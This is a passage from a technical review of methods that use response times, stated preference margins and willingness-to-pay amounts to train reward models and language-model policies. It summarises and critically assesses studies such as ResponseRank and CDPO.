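*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tests the ratio of choice to response time in a program that selects which pairs of options to show a person. The program has a limited amount of the person's time to find their favourite option. It assumes that each option's score is a weighted sum of its features, calculates the ratio for each pair, and then uses linear regression to estimate the weights.

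The researchers used three datasets in which 42, 31 and 39 people chose between snacks or between gambles with food as prizes. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the program's questions. In all three datasets, the program identified the best option more reliably when it used response times as well as choices. In a separate simulation, response times helped most when preferences were strong and made little difference when preferences were weak.

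Although choices are more informative for close pairs, asking mainly about those pairs did worse for the same total time, partly because people take longer over them. But the simulated people all followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results do not show how well the method would work with real people who depart from it.

#### Robust losses

This method needs several answers to each question, whereas most preference datasets have one. Sawarni and colleagues therefore train one model to predict the average time for any pair and another to make a first estimate r̃ of its score gap. They then learn the final gap r by minimising the average of

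(Y − (T − t)·r̃ − r·t)²,

where Y is the choice, T is the recorded time and t is the predicted average time, with a barrier of 1.

A simpler loss leaves out the middle term, but then any error in t carries over to r. With the middle term, the error in r is proportional to the product of the errors in r̃ and t. For example, suppose the true gap is 2, the first estimate is 10 per cent too low and the predicted time is 10 per cent too high. The simpler loss gives a gap of 1.82, and the robust loss 1.98.

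In one simulation, a random neural network supplied the true scores and the learner saw 2,000 comparisons. The table gives the results for the lowest and highest barriers tested. Regret is the reward lost by picking the wrong item from new pairs.

| Method | Squared error, barrier 0.5 | Squared error, barrier 2.5 | Regret, barrier 0.5 | Regret, barrier 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 13.1 | 20.2 | 0.298 | 0.376 |
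| Times, simpler loss | 10.3 | 13.2 | 0.254 | 0.317 |
| Times, robust loss | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

Response times improved the estimates of the gaps more than they improved the resulting decisions. With the highest barrier, the robust loss halved the squared error but reduced regret by only 18 per cent. The robust loss also had the lowest error in a test with pictures from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images. But Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and times for that test too, using another model's scores as the true rewards.

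*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends this approach to other models of decision-making. It notes that many experiments already contain usable response times because their software recorded the time of each answer.

#### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the weaker assumption that, among similar comparisons, faster answers indicate stronger preferences. They group comparisons by features that affect speed, such as who answered, and rank the comparisons within each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster comparisons in each group.

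If a group contains comparisons with predicted gaps s₁, s₂ and so on, the model gives comparison i a probability of

e^(sᵢ) / (1 + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

of coming first. It removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for the next place. The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last in the target ranking. With only one real comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

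ResponseRank uses only the order of the gaps between scores but, as in Debreu's theorem, that order can identify the scores up to an affine transformation if the items are varied enough. In simulations where some groups answered faster than others, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four judgements per pair. Ranking the comparisons by real response time produced poor results, even though they were grouped by worker and text length. Ranking them by how many of the four workers agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking them by whether workers called their preference slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

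The improvement from using agreement is evidence that more information about each pair can help. But agreement measures how often people choose an option, not how strongly each person prefers it, so low agreement can reflect either weak preferences or disagreement between people.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed to indicate preference strength because MultiPref workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them. Reading time is another likely problem. If one of two long answers contains a disastrous error in its last paragraph, a judge may need four minutes to reach it and one second to choose, so a strong preference looks like a weak one. Drift-diffusion models allow for reading time, but many treat it as a constant. This is more reasonable for snacks, where the fitted constant was between 0.1 and 1.9 seconds, than for texts of different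 lengths and difficulty. Crowdworkers may also stop to check their phones. Any of these delays could easily hide a one-second difference in decision time.

### Stated margins

Asking people how much better an answer is avoids the problem of reading time. In HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, annotators rate how much better the preferred answer is as 1, 2 or 3. Some training methods turn these ratings into margins, so that the reward model or policy has to favor the preferred answer by more when the annotator found it much better.

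Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, ask whether margins can also reveal how noisy judgements are on each prompt. In their model, the log odds that a judge perceives a lead of more than c are

(Δ − c)/q,

where Δ is the true reward gap and q is the amount of noise on the prompt. Choices alone, where c is zero, reveal only the ratio of Δ to q.

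A single comparison with a known margin cannot separate the gap from the noise either, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. Suppose judges perceive a lead of more than 2 units 73.1 per cent of the time, so the log odds are 1. A gap of 3 with noise of 1 and a gap of 4 with noise of 2 both fit. A second margin for the same pair resolves this, much as a second threshold did for Fang and colleagues' anchors. If the log odds of perceiving a lead of more than 1 unit are 1.5, the noise must be 2 and the gap 4.

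Comparisons among three answers can also be enough. The gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C, so adding the first two log odds and subtracting the third eliminates the rewards. What remains is

−(c_AB + c_BC − c_AC)/q.

If all three margins are 1, this equals −1/q, so we can recover the noise. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, it equals zero whatever the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the log odds determine the noise and the gaps unless we can assign each answer a number so that every margin is the difference between its two answers' numbers. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 produce margins of 1, 1 and 2, so we cannot recover the noise from those margins, or from any others that add up exactly, as true reward gaps do.

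Few prompts in existing datasets have enough comparisons for this result to apply. Excluding records that compare an answer with itself, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data meet the condition, and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2 do. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the log odds, but an annotator marks only one category. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a network to predict a scale for each prompt from its features, and do not claim that this scale equals the true noise.

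They used the predicted scales and margins to train Llama-3.1-8B with a version of DPO that also corrects for answer length. Scored by a reward model, the new policy beat one trained with standard DPO on 68.0 per cent of 400 prompts and 65.3 per cent of another 800. With the same scale for every prompt, it won on 62.0 and 56.6 per cent. A policy trained with margins but no predicted scale or length correction won on 58.1 and 54.8 per cent, so most of the improvement on the larger set came from those two additions. Each result comes from a single training run.

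Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether the strength marks contain useful information. They hid one annotator's judgement of each pair and kept the pairs on which the others agreed. The hidden annotator chose the same answer 96.4 per cent of the time when the others had expressed weak preferences, and in all 2,065 cases when they had expressed strong ones. Strong marks therefore predict agreement, but the result does not show whether a mark of 3 represents three times the gap of a mark of 1, or whether strong marks come from larger gaps or less noise.

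### Willingness to pay

Amounts of money have an advantage over categories such as "slightly better" because $5 is five times as much as $1. They also put improvements in responses to different prompts on the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem shows that ordinal data cannot guarantee this.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers to choose the better of two chatbot answers and name the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the other. In some cases, they gave the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 judgements of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. The labellers said that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time each comparison took.

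The stated payments measure reward gaps if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Slocum prove that unlimited, accurate payment data are enough to select the developer's preferred model. Their training method, CDPO, resembles DPO but adjusts the policy until its score gaps match the stated payments.

#### Predicting held-out payments

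Whitfill and Slocum compared the gaps learned by CDPO and DPO with payments that neither method had seen. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92 per cent lower than DPO's. They take this as evidence that payments contain information about strength of preference that the Bradley-Terry model does not recover from choices.

This test favours CDPO because only CDPO trained on payments, and it did so by minimising squared error, the measure used in the test. Even if payment sizes had been random, CDPO could have reduced its error by learning to predict moderate gaps, while nothing in DPO's training keeps its gaps close to typical payments. A fairer comparison would use some payments to convert DPO's gaps into dollars before testing both methods.

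Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. But the model's logistic curve describes the noise in choices between two answers and does not restrict how the gap between answers varies from one pair to another.

#### Training experiments

The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence that payments can help with trade-offs between prompts. However, these figures may overstate the improvement, because Whitfill and Slocum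 piloted several versions and expanded one that looked promising.

In a second experiment, they trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, using an existing reward model to supply the true rewards. CDPO's average reward was 50 per cent higher than DPO's, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But CDPO received the exact reward gaps, whereas people's stated payments contain errors.

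The third experiment trained the same model on CardinalPrefs. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the preferred answer in held-out comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each improvement and classified whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
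| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was somewhat less accurate than DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as one would hope if labellers pay more for substance. But both methods did little better than chance overall, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. With a weaker penalty, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65 per cent of the time and DPO 50 per cent, but with a stronger one both figures fell to 34 per cent.

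#### What the amounts mean

The labellers never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real payments are usually similar. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor doesn't affect the trade-offs between prompts, but they change if people exaggerate more on some subjects, for example by naming a generous sum for medical accuracy because it seems the responsible thing to do.

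Different labellers may also value different things. They agreed with one another about 67 per cent of the time on a small, separate set of comparisons. Only one labeller judged each training comparison, so an unusually high amount could reflect an important improvement or one person's taste. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so the labellers' amounts are useful only if they resemble what the developer would pay.

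Money is harder to interpret when the aim is to serve many people. In the college admissions example, a low-income student might offer $5 to learn about a grant, while a rich customer might offer $10 to avoid reading about it. The student could still have far more at stake, because $5 is a larger sacrifice on a low income. Time is similar, since an extra minute of effort is a greater burden for someone who is tired or busy.

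Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's dollar amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in how freely people spend, but also real differences in how much they care. If a rich customer cares little about any of the answers and offers between $0 and $1 for each, the division gives those offers as much influence as a student's.
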